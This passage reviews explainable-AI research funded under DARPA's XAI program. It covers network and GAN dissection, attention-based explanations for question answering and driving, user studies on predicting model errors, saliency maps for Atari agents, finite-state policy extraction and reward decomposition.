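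The training pictures had labels only for scenes, not objects, and five of those labels had to do with aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Unit 150 nevertheless matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. The researchers then tested the unit on pictures from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. They classified a picture as an airplane if the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4, and this separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% accuracy. Airplanes and non-airplanes counted equally in this figure, so guessing would give 50%.

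The researchers removed each of the 512 units in turn to see which ones a scene class depends on, and ranked them by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that class on the training images. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on new images, without retraining the network. For "ski resort", the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy, ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
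|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Comparing the last two rows makes it less likely that the collapse after 20 removals was a side effect of disturbing the network. Setting units to zero does give the later layers inputs they did not receive in training, much as blacking out a patch of a photograph does. But removing the other 492 units is a far larger disturbance, and it lowered accuracy on ski resorts by only 3.7 points. On average across all 365 scenes, accuracy for a class fell to 53.0% without its 20 most important units, and dropped by only 3.6 points when those were the only ones left.

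Bau and colleagues also used the names to describe an adversarial attack, an invisible change to a ski-resort photograph that made the network classify it as a bedroom. The change weakened activations in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and strengthened activations in units for beds, sofas and people's heads in places where the photograph showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones that ablation had shown to be important for the true class or the false one.

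### Adding and removing objects in generated images

The MIT group also dissected networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network, which is trained to distinguish these images from real photographs. The generator is trained to produce images that the second network cannot distinguish from photographs. A unit in the generator may help draw a tree, but it cannot be detecting one in the image, because the unit is active before the image exists.

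Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, measured this directly, again with support from the XAI program. They forced a set of units *U* to zero at some positions and, separately, to a fixed high value. A segmentation network then measured how much of a concept *c*, such as trees, appeared in the resulting images. The average causal effect is the difference:

δ(*U* → *c*) = E[amount of *c* with *U* forced on] − E[amount of *c* with *U* forced off]

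Objects usually depended on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. The researchers therefore gave each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1. They adjusted all the strengths by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that kept most of them small, and then ranked the units by their final strengths.

In a generator of conference rooms, switching off one set of 20 units removed most of the people, another set most of the curtains, and a third most of the windows. Switching off the sets for tables and chairs only made those objects smaller and sparser. In a generator of bedrooms, windows were about as hard to remove as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an object is hard to remove when the generator never learned to produce the room without it. Nearly every conference room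 in the training photographs, for example, has chairs.

The 2020 study chose which units to switch off by their labels instead of their effects. In a network that generated images of church exteriors, Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% while the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had stood in front of a church, the new image showed walls and windows, so the generator had computed parts of the building that trees would normally hide.

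Adding objects depended more on the surroundings. The researchers set 20 door units to a high value at one position at a time. On a wall, a door appeared in a size and style that suited the building, and the easiest place to add one was on top of an existing window. In the sky or on a tree, the same values had almost no effect.

The door units are in an early layer, which represents the whole image as an 8 × 8 grid, and every later layer combines their output with that of other units at the same and surrounding positions. The later layers produce a door if those other units carry the pattern for a wall, but suppress the door signal if they carry the pattern for sky. Training explains this in general terms, because the generator learned from photographs in which doors are always in buildings. Bau and colleagues left open in 2018 how the later layers do it.

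Switching off some units also improved the pictures. A person took about ten minutes to find 20 units, out of 512 in one layer, that were most strongly activated by images with visible flaws. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Crowd workers preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time. The researchers also built a painting program that works by switching units, so a brush stroke labelled "dome" or "tree" switches on 20 units at that spot. The MIT members of BBN's team later moved from switching units to editing a generator's weights.

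### Named units in the question-answering system

BBN's question-answering system, EQUAS, included lists of feature names among its explanations. Zhou and colleagues describe how to get such a list from dissected units, using a classifier whose score for a class is a weighted sum of unit activations, *s* = Σ *wₙxₙ*. Each product *wₙxₙ* is one unit's exact contribution to the score, so the explanation names the units with the largest products and outlines where each was active. For a picture classified as "gardening", the units were named person, arm, plate and potted plant. Another gardening picture was misclassified as "cutting vegetables", and the list showed that this happened because a unit named "table" was active on the ground.

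The arithmetic in such a list accurately reflects the last step of the computation, but the names are uncertain, because "plate" may be only the nearest word in the vocabulary for what activates the unit. Ferguson and colleagues found that fixed explanations of this kind helped people judge the system's overall competence, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would answer a particular question correctly. They do not report the effect of the names separately from that of the heat maps and sentences.

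### The dispute over low overlap scores

An IoU of 9.0% seems a weak basis for calling a unit an airplane detector. Freiesleben (2023) made this objection in detail in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. On his definition, part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it takes away the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that the evidence from network dissection is weak on both counts. Even the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%. The researchers set the cut-off at 4% without explaining why, yet only a small fraction of units in ResNet, their most interpretable network, passed it. Up to 37 of ResNet's units shared the name "airplane".

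IoU scores cannot be read as percentages of agreement, partly because the fixed threshold limits how high they can go, as the sky example shows. In the 2020 version, no unit can reach 4% for a concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions. The segmentation network that supplied the concepts is also imprecise, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects against human annotation. *GAN Dissection* instead fitted the threshold to each pair of unit and concept, and a unit for dining tables reached 34%.

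Zhou and colleagues chose the strict threshold because, with a looser one, their units for horses and for paintings both matched "brown" best. They also report that moving the 4% cut-off changes how many units get names but not how the networks rank against one another. The cut-off is therefore acceptable for comparing networks, which was its first use, but this doesn't show that a unit at 4% is accurately named.

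Unit 150 detects airplanes fairly well when its activation is strongest, but its low score suggests that it also responds to other things when its activation is weaker. Only 500 of the 36,500 test images come from the five aviation scenes, so airplanes almost certainly cover less than 1% of the total area. If so, an IoU of 9.0% implies that more than 80% of the unit's active region lies outside the marked airplanes. Some of this is blur around their edges, because the unit's map has only 14 × 14 positions, but probably not all of it. The result on ImageNet is better because it uses only the unit's peak activation in each picture.

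Freiesleben relied on the 2018 ablations to judge the units' function. He estimated that removing one unit reduced accuracy on the affected class by around 8% on average, and inferred that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to ResNet's recognition of airplanes. Nobody seems to have run that test, but results from removing units in groups make the inference doubtful. In the 2018 study, removing the ten units that mattered most to a class cut accuracy on it by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect. In the 2020 study, removing 20 units brought recognition of a scene close to chance.

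These results show that each class depends on a few units. They do not fully show that the units do what their names suggest, because the researchers chose the units by how much damage their removal caused and looked at the names afterwards. Snow, mountains, houses and trees make sense for a ski resort, but a reader could explain many lists of four nouns after the fact. A better test is whether the concept scores predict the damage. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple model on the units of three networks to predict, from a unit's overlap with every concept, which of the 365 scenes its removal would affect most. On two other networks, the model was right 38.67% of the time, far above chance. A unit's highest overlap with any one concept was only weakly related to how much damage its removal did.

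The tree experiment is the most direct answer to Freiesleben, who called GAN dissection "a strong step in the right direction". The researchers selected units by name, switched them off and saw the named object shrink while the rest of the picture stayed intact, though nearly half of the tree area survived. Both of Freiesleben's conditions hold, at least in part, for that group of 20 units, but not for a single unit. In a generator of kitchens, unit 314 matched windows, and its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large one. Yet the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units must be able to produce them. Researchers still disagreed about whether single neurons are the right parts to name when interpretability research returned to them in 2026.

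## Explaining answers about images and driving decisions, 2018–2021

The Berkeley team built systems that explain their outputs in English and highlight the parts of an image the explanations refer to. It built them for visual question answering, naming activities in photographs and driving. The teams led by SRI International and Raytheon BBN built interfaces for question answering and tested whether explanations helped users tell when a system was wrong. Most of these systems show an attention map, which is a heat map of the weights the network computes while producing its output.

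### How attention maps work

An attention layer takes a convolutional network's feature maps and treats the values at each position as one vector, *xᵢ*. It gives each position a score *aᵢ*, which in question answering depends on the question as well as the image. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(*aᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*)

The next layer receives the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ*xᵢ*. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first dominates the sum. Grad-CAM works backwards from a finished output, whereas an attention map displays weights the network has already used. A large weight shows that the features at a position made up much of the sum, but not what later layers did with them.

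### Written reasons and visual evidence

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that answers a question, writes a reason for its answer and highlights the evidence. Gunning and Aha list the model as the Berkeley team's post hoc method.

1. An answering network combines the image, as a 14 × 14 grid, with the question. It computes an attention map and picks one of 3,000 answers.
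2. An explanation network takes the image, the question and the chosen answer, and computes a second attention map.
3. The features weighted by the second map go to a recurrent network, which writes a sentence one word at a time.

Asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about a picture of a hot dog, the model answered "no", wrote a reason that mentioned the hot dog and its toppings, and highlighted the hot dog in the picture.

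To train the model that writes explanations, Park and colleagues collected two datasets containing thousands of reasons written by people. For VQA-X, annotators received an image, a question and its answer, and wrote a clause to follow the word "because", according to *Attentive Explanations* (2017), an early account of the project. The researchers chose questions that, according to an earlier survey, a person must be at least nine years old to answer, because simpler ones, such as the colour of a banana, leave little to explain. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers, which exposes a model that has memorised one reason per question. VQA-X has 41,817 reasons for 32,886 question-answer pairs.

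ACT-X contains 54,090 explanations, three for each of 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. Annotators were told the activity in each photograph and had to explain how they could tell, using at least ten words and without naming the activity. For samples of both datasets, annotators also outlined the image regions that best justified the answer. *Capabilities by Tag*, the catalogue of the program's toolkit, XAITK, lists both datasets.

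Judges compared the model's reasons with human ones for 1,000 correct answers from each dataset. They rated the model's reason at least as good as the human one in 45.1% of cases on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X. Without the second attention map, these figures fell to 40.1% and 21.4%. The model wrote equally fluent reasons for its mistakes. After misclassifying one photograph as "vacuuming", it highlighted an object that looked like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a reason to match.

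The annotators explained why the right answer was right without knowing anything about the network, so a model trained on their sentences learns what a person would say in support of an answer. The highlighted regions have the same limitation, because the user sees a second map and not the one the network used to choose its answer. In Park and colleagues' measurements on ACT-X, the second map had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the regions people had outlined, while the answering network's own map had a correlation of 0.01. On VQA-X, the figures were 0.34 and 0.22. Park and colleagues present this as better localisation, which it is if the aim is to find evidence that people accept.

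### A driving controller that gives reasons

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, call justifications of this kind "rationalizations" and contrast them with introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state. With some funding from the XAI program, they tried to produce introspective explanations by tying a text generator to the attention of a driving network.

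The controller takes the latest four frames from a dashboard camera and measurements such as speed. It applies attention to a 12 × 20 grid of features and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. Kim and colleagues trained it to imitate human drivers in recorded videos. They then froze it and trained three versions of the text generator, all of which also received the controller's predictions.

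- With strong alignment, the generator receives features that the controller's attention has already weighted.
- With weak alignment, the generator computes its own attention map α′, but training penalises its distance from the controller's map α. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ αᵢ(log αᵢ − log α′ᵢ), which is zero when the maps are identical.
- The rationalisation version computes its own map without a penalty.

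The training sentences came from a new dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), with 6,984 videos totaling more than 77 hours of driving. Crowd workers who knew US driving rules imagined they were driving instructors. They marked the start and end of each action, then entered what the driver did in one box and the reason in another, for example "The car slows down" and "because it is about to merge with the busy highway".

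In one video, the controller put weight on the vehicle in front. The aligned generators produced the explanation that the car ahead was moving slowly, while the rationalisation version produced the explanation that the car was turning right. On CIDEr-D, which measures how many phrases a text shares with human-written ones, the best weakly aligned version scored 69.5, the best strongly aligned version 66.1 and the rationalisation version 62.0. The versions differed less in human evaluation, where judges accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations. The evaluation used 250 clips, so the weakly aligned version beat the rationalisation version by five clips.

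Text scores well on both measures if an observer of the video would agree with it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were not the drivers and that nobody could collect true explanations of what the controller was doing. The alignment makes the text more likely to concern what the controller used, but they did not test this. They could, for example, have removed a red light from the video and checked whether both the braking and the sentence changed.

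Kim and colleagues added a penalty for spread-out attention, which made the attention maps more compact and improved the explanations. But the penalty also raised the controller's mean error in acceleration from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s² at the setting they used for the human ratings.

### The dispute over attention in 2019

The driving model's explanations are introspective only if its attention map shows what influenced the controller. Kim and colleagues wrote that only regions inside the map can affect the output. This is not strictly true, because the attention weights are never zero and each feature vector also carries information from neighbouring parts of the image. They also noted that some highlighted regions may have no effect. In 2017 Kim and Canny tested highlighted patches of an earlier controller's maps and discarded those that did not significantly change its output, which removed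 about 60% of the strongly highlighted pixels. The 2018 model did not use this filter.

Researchers in language processing argued over the same question in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks that classified texts and answered questions. The attention weights on words correlated only weakly with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the change in output after deleting a word. Shuffling the weights often changed the output only slightly. Jain and Wallace could also usually find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. One negative film review, for instance, scored 0.01 under two very different attention maps. They concluded that such a map cannot be presented as the reason for a prediction.

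Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time while the rest of the network stayed fixed. A trained network computes its attention weights from the input, so weights that no trained network would produce are weak evidence of how it works. They instead trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention. How well this worked depended on the dataset. When they transferred the weights to a simpler classifier that processed each word separately, the original weights gave better accuracy than those from the imitating networks, so the original weights held information about which words mattered. They also found that on some of the datasets a network with equal weights for every word did about as well, which makes those datasets a poor test of attention.

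Jain and Wallace's finding that more than one attention map can fit the same prediction is compatible with Wiegreffe and Pinter's finding that a map can still be informative. Neither paper showed that a given map is faithful. Showing this for the driving controller would take a causal test like Kim and Canny's.

### A controller that takes advice

*Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) introduced a controller that accepted remarks such as "there is a pedestrian pushing a stroller through the crosswalk", which a person had to supply during the drive. In *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) supplied most of the advice during training instead, again with money from the XAI program.

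The system first writes an observation, such as "the road is wet". A second module, trained on BDD-X's pairs of reasons and actions, turns the observation into a command, such as "slow down". The controller then predicts the car's path from the command and the image. The text is therefore an input to the driving decision, and a person can replace it. The 2018 model produced its explanation after the decision, so the explanation could not affect it. The median error in the predicted path was 0.65 metres, compared with 1.35 metres for earlier controllers that took commands.

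Kim and colleagues then ran the system in CARLA, a driving simulator. It failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at a stop marking. It failed less often when they entered the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people rated their trust on a five-point scale. Seeing the attention maps and sentences raised trust slightly, and seeing the car before and after advice raised it significantly.

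Turek reported in 2021, as a main finding of the program, that advisability improves trust "significantly beyond explanations alone". The experiment does not isolate that effect, because people in the advice condition saw the car fail and then drive better, and better driving could raise trust by itself. The advice also supplied the fact the car had missed, which requires a passenger who is watching the road. DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, but a higher average rating does not show that people trusted the car more when it was reliable and less when it was not.

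### The SRI and EQUAS interfaces

SRI's show-and-tell interface combined highlighted evidence with text. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), Alipour, Schulze and colleagues tested a version in which users could see an attention map, boxes around the five objects with the highest average attention, a graph of how the objects were related, and a short description of the most relevant regions. With "active attention", a user could redraw the attention map. The system then multiplied the image features by the new map and answered the question again.

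Only part of each explanation came from the question-answering network. The boxes, relations and descriptions were human annotations from the Visual Genome image collection, and the interface used attention to choose among them. A sentence could therefore name an object correctly even if the network had misidentified it.

BBN planned four explanation modes for EQUAS: statements in English, visualisations of the evidence, similar cases, and arguments against rejected alternatives. The statements included the names of labelled units. Ferguson and colleagues describe a method that combines a case with a rejected alternative. To explain why a network classified a bird as an Eared Grebe rather than a Horned Grebe, the method takes a photograph of a Horned Grebe and finds a small region in each picture. Pasting the Horned Grebe's region over the Eared Grebe's pushes the classification towards Horned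 Grebe, so the two regions show how the species differ.

The team used these pairs to teach people to recognise birds. On new photographs, people scored 78.77% after training with the pairs, 74.29% after training with Grad-CAM maps and 71.09% without explanations. The explanations helped people learn about birds, which is a different purpose from helping them learn when a network fails.

EQUAS also used explanations to choose its answers. For each of its leading answers, it retrieved supporting reasons from VQA-X's training set, scored how well they fitted the image, and used the scores to choose again. This raised the accuracy of one question-answering network by 4.5 points and of a stronger one by 1.2. BBN's use of VQA-X built directly on Berkeley's work in the same program.

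### Can users predict when the model is right?

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a study run at Georgia Tech. The paper lists DARPA among several sponsors without naming the XAI program, though co-author Devi Parikh was on BBN's team. Each of 280 crowd workers saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different images, fifty for practice and fifty for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

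Practice with feedback raised people's accuracy at predicting whether the model would succeed or fail from 62.66% to about 76%, and their accuracy at predicting its exact answer from 21.27% to 51.11%. People learned, for example, that the model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Three kinds of explanation made no significant difference, with or without feedback: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, attention maps, and Grad-CAM maps.

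The bars may have been unhelpful because they held little information. A small network trained on the same five numbers predicted failures with only 61.43% accuracy. The Grad-CAM maps seem to have held more, since a network given those maps and the question reached 73.14%. People did not extract that information from the maps, but they had far fewer examples to learn from than the network did.

SRI's first study did find that explanations helped. Alipour and colleagues divided 90 participants into a control group and five groups that saw different explanations, and collected 10,513 predictions. The explanation groups predicted more accurately overall, but the gain was significant only where the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 where it was right). The group that saw every explanation did no better than the others, and some of its members said the displays were overwhelming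 or contradicted one another. Where the model was wrong, people who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions. Active attention made users more confident but less accurate than the plain attention map did.

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues investigated why attention maps mislead people. Users expected a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture. But the maps matched human attention about equally well whether the model was right (a correlation of 0.32) or wrong (0.31). For example, a model can attend to the right truck and still answer "pickup" instead of "dump".

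SRI added error maps. Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the image, question, attention weights and answer scores, whether the question-answering network would fail. They applied Grad-CAM to the second network's "failure" output to produce the error map. If the map highlights a region, such as a truck, the user has reason to doubt the answer even if the attention map looks sensible. The error map explains why the second network predicts a failure, which may differ from why the first one fails. Ray and colleagues say they aimed for helpfulness rather than faithfulness.

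The abstract gives an "expected 30%" improvement, but the results table shows a gain of about three percentage points, from 57.18% without explanations to 60.00% or 60.13% with the two versions of the maps. With the first version, accuracy rose by 11 points where the model was wrong and fell by 4.5 where it was right, as would happen if the maps mainly made people more suspicious of the model. With the second version, accuracy rose in both cases, by 5.8 and 1.2 points. The failure-predicting network was about 70% accurate on its own, so showing users its prediction might have helped more than showing them a map of it.

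These results seem to conflict with an earlier Berkeley result. Park and colleagues asked people to judge whether their model had answered correctly, and found large gains.

| Study | Explanation | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, VQA-X | Written reason and attention map | 57.5% | 70.0% |
| Park and colleagues, ACT-X | Written reason and attention map | 51.5% | 80.5% |
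| Ray and colleagues | Attention map | 57.18% | 56.87% |
| Ray and colleagues | Attention map and error map | 57.18% | 60.13% |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Written rules about the system | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues' judges saw the correct answer, and the model had written its reason to fit its own answer. If the correct activity is "mowing lawn" and the reason describes someone cleaning a carpet, the judge can tell that the model was wrong without learning how it works. A heat map rarely reveals the model's answer this clearly. On ACT-X, written reasons from a version without the attention map already brought accuracy to 76.5%.

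Chandrasekaran and colleagues repeated one question 100 times and included yes-or-no and counting questions, so feedback alone could teach people how the model tended to answer. Alipour and colleagues excluded both types of question and drew on 3,969 different image-question pairs, so an explanation could add more. Some of their displays also contained human annotations.

The BBN team wrote the rules in the last row of the table after exploring the system's record. One rule given to users, for instance, was that the system is almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers. The gain of 2.5 points was small but statistically significant, and about as large as the gain from SRI's error maps. The rules required no access to the network's internals.

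## Explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, 2018–2021

An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes hundreds of choices in a row, whereas a question-answering network gives a single answer. The reward for a choice may come much later, so many agents learn values, which are estimates of the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action.

### Heat maps for Atari agents

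Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made heat maps for agents that play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. Their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, acknowledges a DARPA contract without naming the program. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an overview of the Oregon State team's user studies, gives the same contract number and thanks Turek and Gunning for leading the XAI program.

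Each Atari agent was a single network with two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the value of the current situation. To find out how much a part of the screen matters, the researchers blurred it and measured how far the outputs moved. Let *I* be the current frame, *A*(*I*) a blurred copy of the whole frame, and *M* a soft-edged spot centred on pixel (*i*, *j*), with values near 1 in the middle that fall towards 0 further out. The altered frame is

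Φ(*I*, *i*, *j*) = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A*(*I*) ⊙ *M*

It is blurred at the spot and almost unchanged elsewhere. The saliency of the spot for the actor is

S(*i*, *j*) = ½ ‖π(*I*) − π(Φ)‖²

Here π is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The agent's memory of earlier frames stays unchanged. For the critic, the saliency is half the squared change in its estimate.

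If the scores for up, down and stay are 2, 0 and 1, and blurring the ball changes them all to 1, the saliency of the ball is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If the blur had instead raised all three scores by 1, the saliency would be 1.5, although the action probabilities would not change. The formula therefore measures how sensitive the network's scores are to a spot, which can differ from how much the choice of action depends on it. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

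The maps changed the researchers' minds about their Pong agent, which beat the built-in opponent in over 95% of games, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The maps showed that, as the ball approached, the network was sensitive to little except its own paddle, and not even to the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against one predictable opponent. In Ms. Pac-Man, several weak agents tracked emptied corridors and ignored the ghosts, which led the researchers to notice that an agent received a reward of zero rather than a penalty when a ghost caught it.

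To test the method on agents with a known flaw, the researchers gave some agents a shortcut to learn. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action as a few grey "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions from these frames. Control agents were trained the same way, but with random hint pixels. Both kinds of agent reached human-level scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games they tried, the heat maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the hints from the controls.

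Thirty-one students then watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without heat maps and then with them. The share who judged the control agent to have the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. With the maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels as the main information the other agent used. Some of the gain may come from a second viewing, but hardly anyone would have guessed the hint pixels without a map. The test was also easy for a heat map, because the shortcut sat in one fixed place, away from everything else in the game.

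### Testing what the heat maps show

A heat map shows where a network is sensitive, but researchers usually want to learn more from it. When it highlights the area around a gap in the wall in Breakout, they tend to say that the agent is aiming at the gap. Atrey, Clary and Jensen examined how often researchers check such claims in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019). They worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a partner on the Charles River Analytics team.

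Of 90 papers reviewed, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about the behaviour of agents, making 46 claims between them. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, beyond where it was "looking". The researchers who made the claims had tested only three with further experiments. In one test they drew more saliency maps from further games, and in the other two they changed something in the picture to see how the agent responded. Some of the claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong.

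Atrey and colleagues also objected to the blurring. Blurring a spot changes the pixels without changing anything in the game, and it produces a frame that the game would never render. The same objection applies to masked photographs. They instead changed the game and had it render the new frame. To do this they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can move a brick or an enemy or rewrite the score. They restated each claim in a falsifiable form: if a certain object is salient, the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then tested three claims on newly trained agents, using the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, gradient-based maps, and maps made by hiding whole objects.

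In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side, so that the ball gets behind the wall and destroys many bricks. If a bright tunnel on the saliency map means that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them, the brightness should move with the tunnel. The researchers tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when they moved it left and grew when they moved it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so it could not be evidence of a general skill of aiming at tunnels. However, the experiment measured only the maps, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels.

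In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers the passages of a board while avoiding enemies. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a familiar sequence of moves. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers every few steps, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps.

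How much reward the agent lost depended on the alteration, but saliency on the score followed nearly the same course every time. For each alteration, the researchers compared the change in reward with the change in saliency. The correlations ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. Even at 0.274, one quantity accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. The maps correctly showed that the network responded to the score display, since changing the display affected how well the agent played, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would make it play worse.

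Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, the researchers found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its brightness on the saliency maps. Nearby enemies had seemed brighter, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats, but that impression came from watching the maps and noticing the cases that fitted. One of the five enemies did show a modest correlation in the expected direction (−0.275), but it almost vanished (−0.028) when the researchers moved that enemy closer and further away themselves.

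Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses about an agent but cannot confirm them. This is compatible with the hint-pixel test, because a map can locate an input that the network depends on, as it did for the hint pixels and the Amidar score, but does not show how the network uses it.

It is less certain that the XAI program paid for this work. The paper acknowledges a US Air Force contract whose number differs from the one Charles River gives for its own DARPA-funded research. However, David Jensen, the senior researcher, co-wrote the Charles River team's retrospective, which cites the paper as a reason for the team's approach.

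### Reducing a policy to a small state machine

A heat map describes one frame at a time, but many agents also carry a memory from step to step, as a list of numbers that the network updates after each observation. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) replaced this memory with a small number of distinct states. The result is a Moore machine, in which each state has a fixed action and each observation moves the machine to its next state.

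1. Train a recurrent policy in the usual way, then let it play and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
2. Train two small networks, one for memory and one for observations, to compress each record into a code and reconstruct the record from it. Every entry in the code must be −1, 0 or +1.
3. Insert the two networks into the policy, so that memory and observations can pass only through the codes. If the score drops, train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.
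4. Let the new network play. Count each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct observation code as a symbol, and tabulate which state follows from each combination.
5. Merge states and symbols that behave identically, using a standard algorithm.

In Pong, one version of the machine had 373 states and 372 observation symbols after step 4. Merging reduced these to 3 states and 10 symbols, and the machine still scored 21, the same as the original network. The three states correspond to the three available actions. Each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so this policy makes no real use of memory and amounts to ten rules, each of which assigns an action to a kind of frame.

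This method can show whether a policy needs its memory to play well, which the sensitivity test could not. Greydanus and colleagues had shrunk the memory of their own Pong agent by 1% and found that the policy reacted most just before the ball hit the paddle. They warned that it might react to any disturbance at that moment. The two agents were different networks, but the Pong machine illustrates why the caution was sensible, since a policy can react to a change in memory that it doesn't need.

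In Bowling, the machine had only one observation symbol, so the policy ignored the screen and played an opening sequence followed by a repeating loop. This was not obvious from watching it play. In Freeway, the policy pressed "up" at every step. The researchers also tested the method on artificial tasks whose smallest correct machine they knew, and recovered that machine exactly in 11 of 12 settings.

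The method worked less well for Breakout, where the original network scored 773 and the best machine 423. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue. That moment is rare in the recordings and the codes reproduced it badly, so the machine did nothing until time ran out. The machines also need interpreting. Koul and colleagues did not work out what the ten kinds of Pong frame had in common, so they could describe how the policy was organised but not what it responded to. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) revisited how to interpret such machines, both for policies trained by reinforcement learning and for those trained to imitate an expert.

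### Splitting the reward into types

The Oregon State team had proposed to work with adaptive programs, in which a programmer leaves some choices open and the program learns to make them through reinforcement learning. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues also had the programmer label the kinds of reward, such as rewards for reaching a goal and penalties for damage. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned this into a general method for explaining why an agent prefers one action to another.

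An ordinary agent learns a single value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in situation *s*, and picks the action with the highest value. With reward decomposition, it learns a separate value for each reward type *c*, and the total is their sum:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c *Q*_c(*s*, *a*)

To compare actions *a*₁ and *a*₂, the researchers subtract one set of values from the other, Δ_c = *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₁) − *Q*_c(*s*, *a*₂), and draw the differences as bars. Suppose a landing craft can either fire its engine or drift. Compared with drifting, firing is worth +6 for avoiding a crash, +3 for position, −2 for fuel and −3 for stability. The total difference is +4, so the agent fires.

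With a dozen reward types, a user would have too many bars to compare. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation. The total disadvantage, *d*, is the sum of the sizes of all the negative differences, and the explanation is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than *d*. In the example, *d* = 2 + 3 = 5. The crash term is 6, which is greater than *d* by itself, so "avoiding a crash" is the minimal sufficient explanation. The better position is a further advantage, but the agent would have fired without it.

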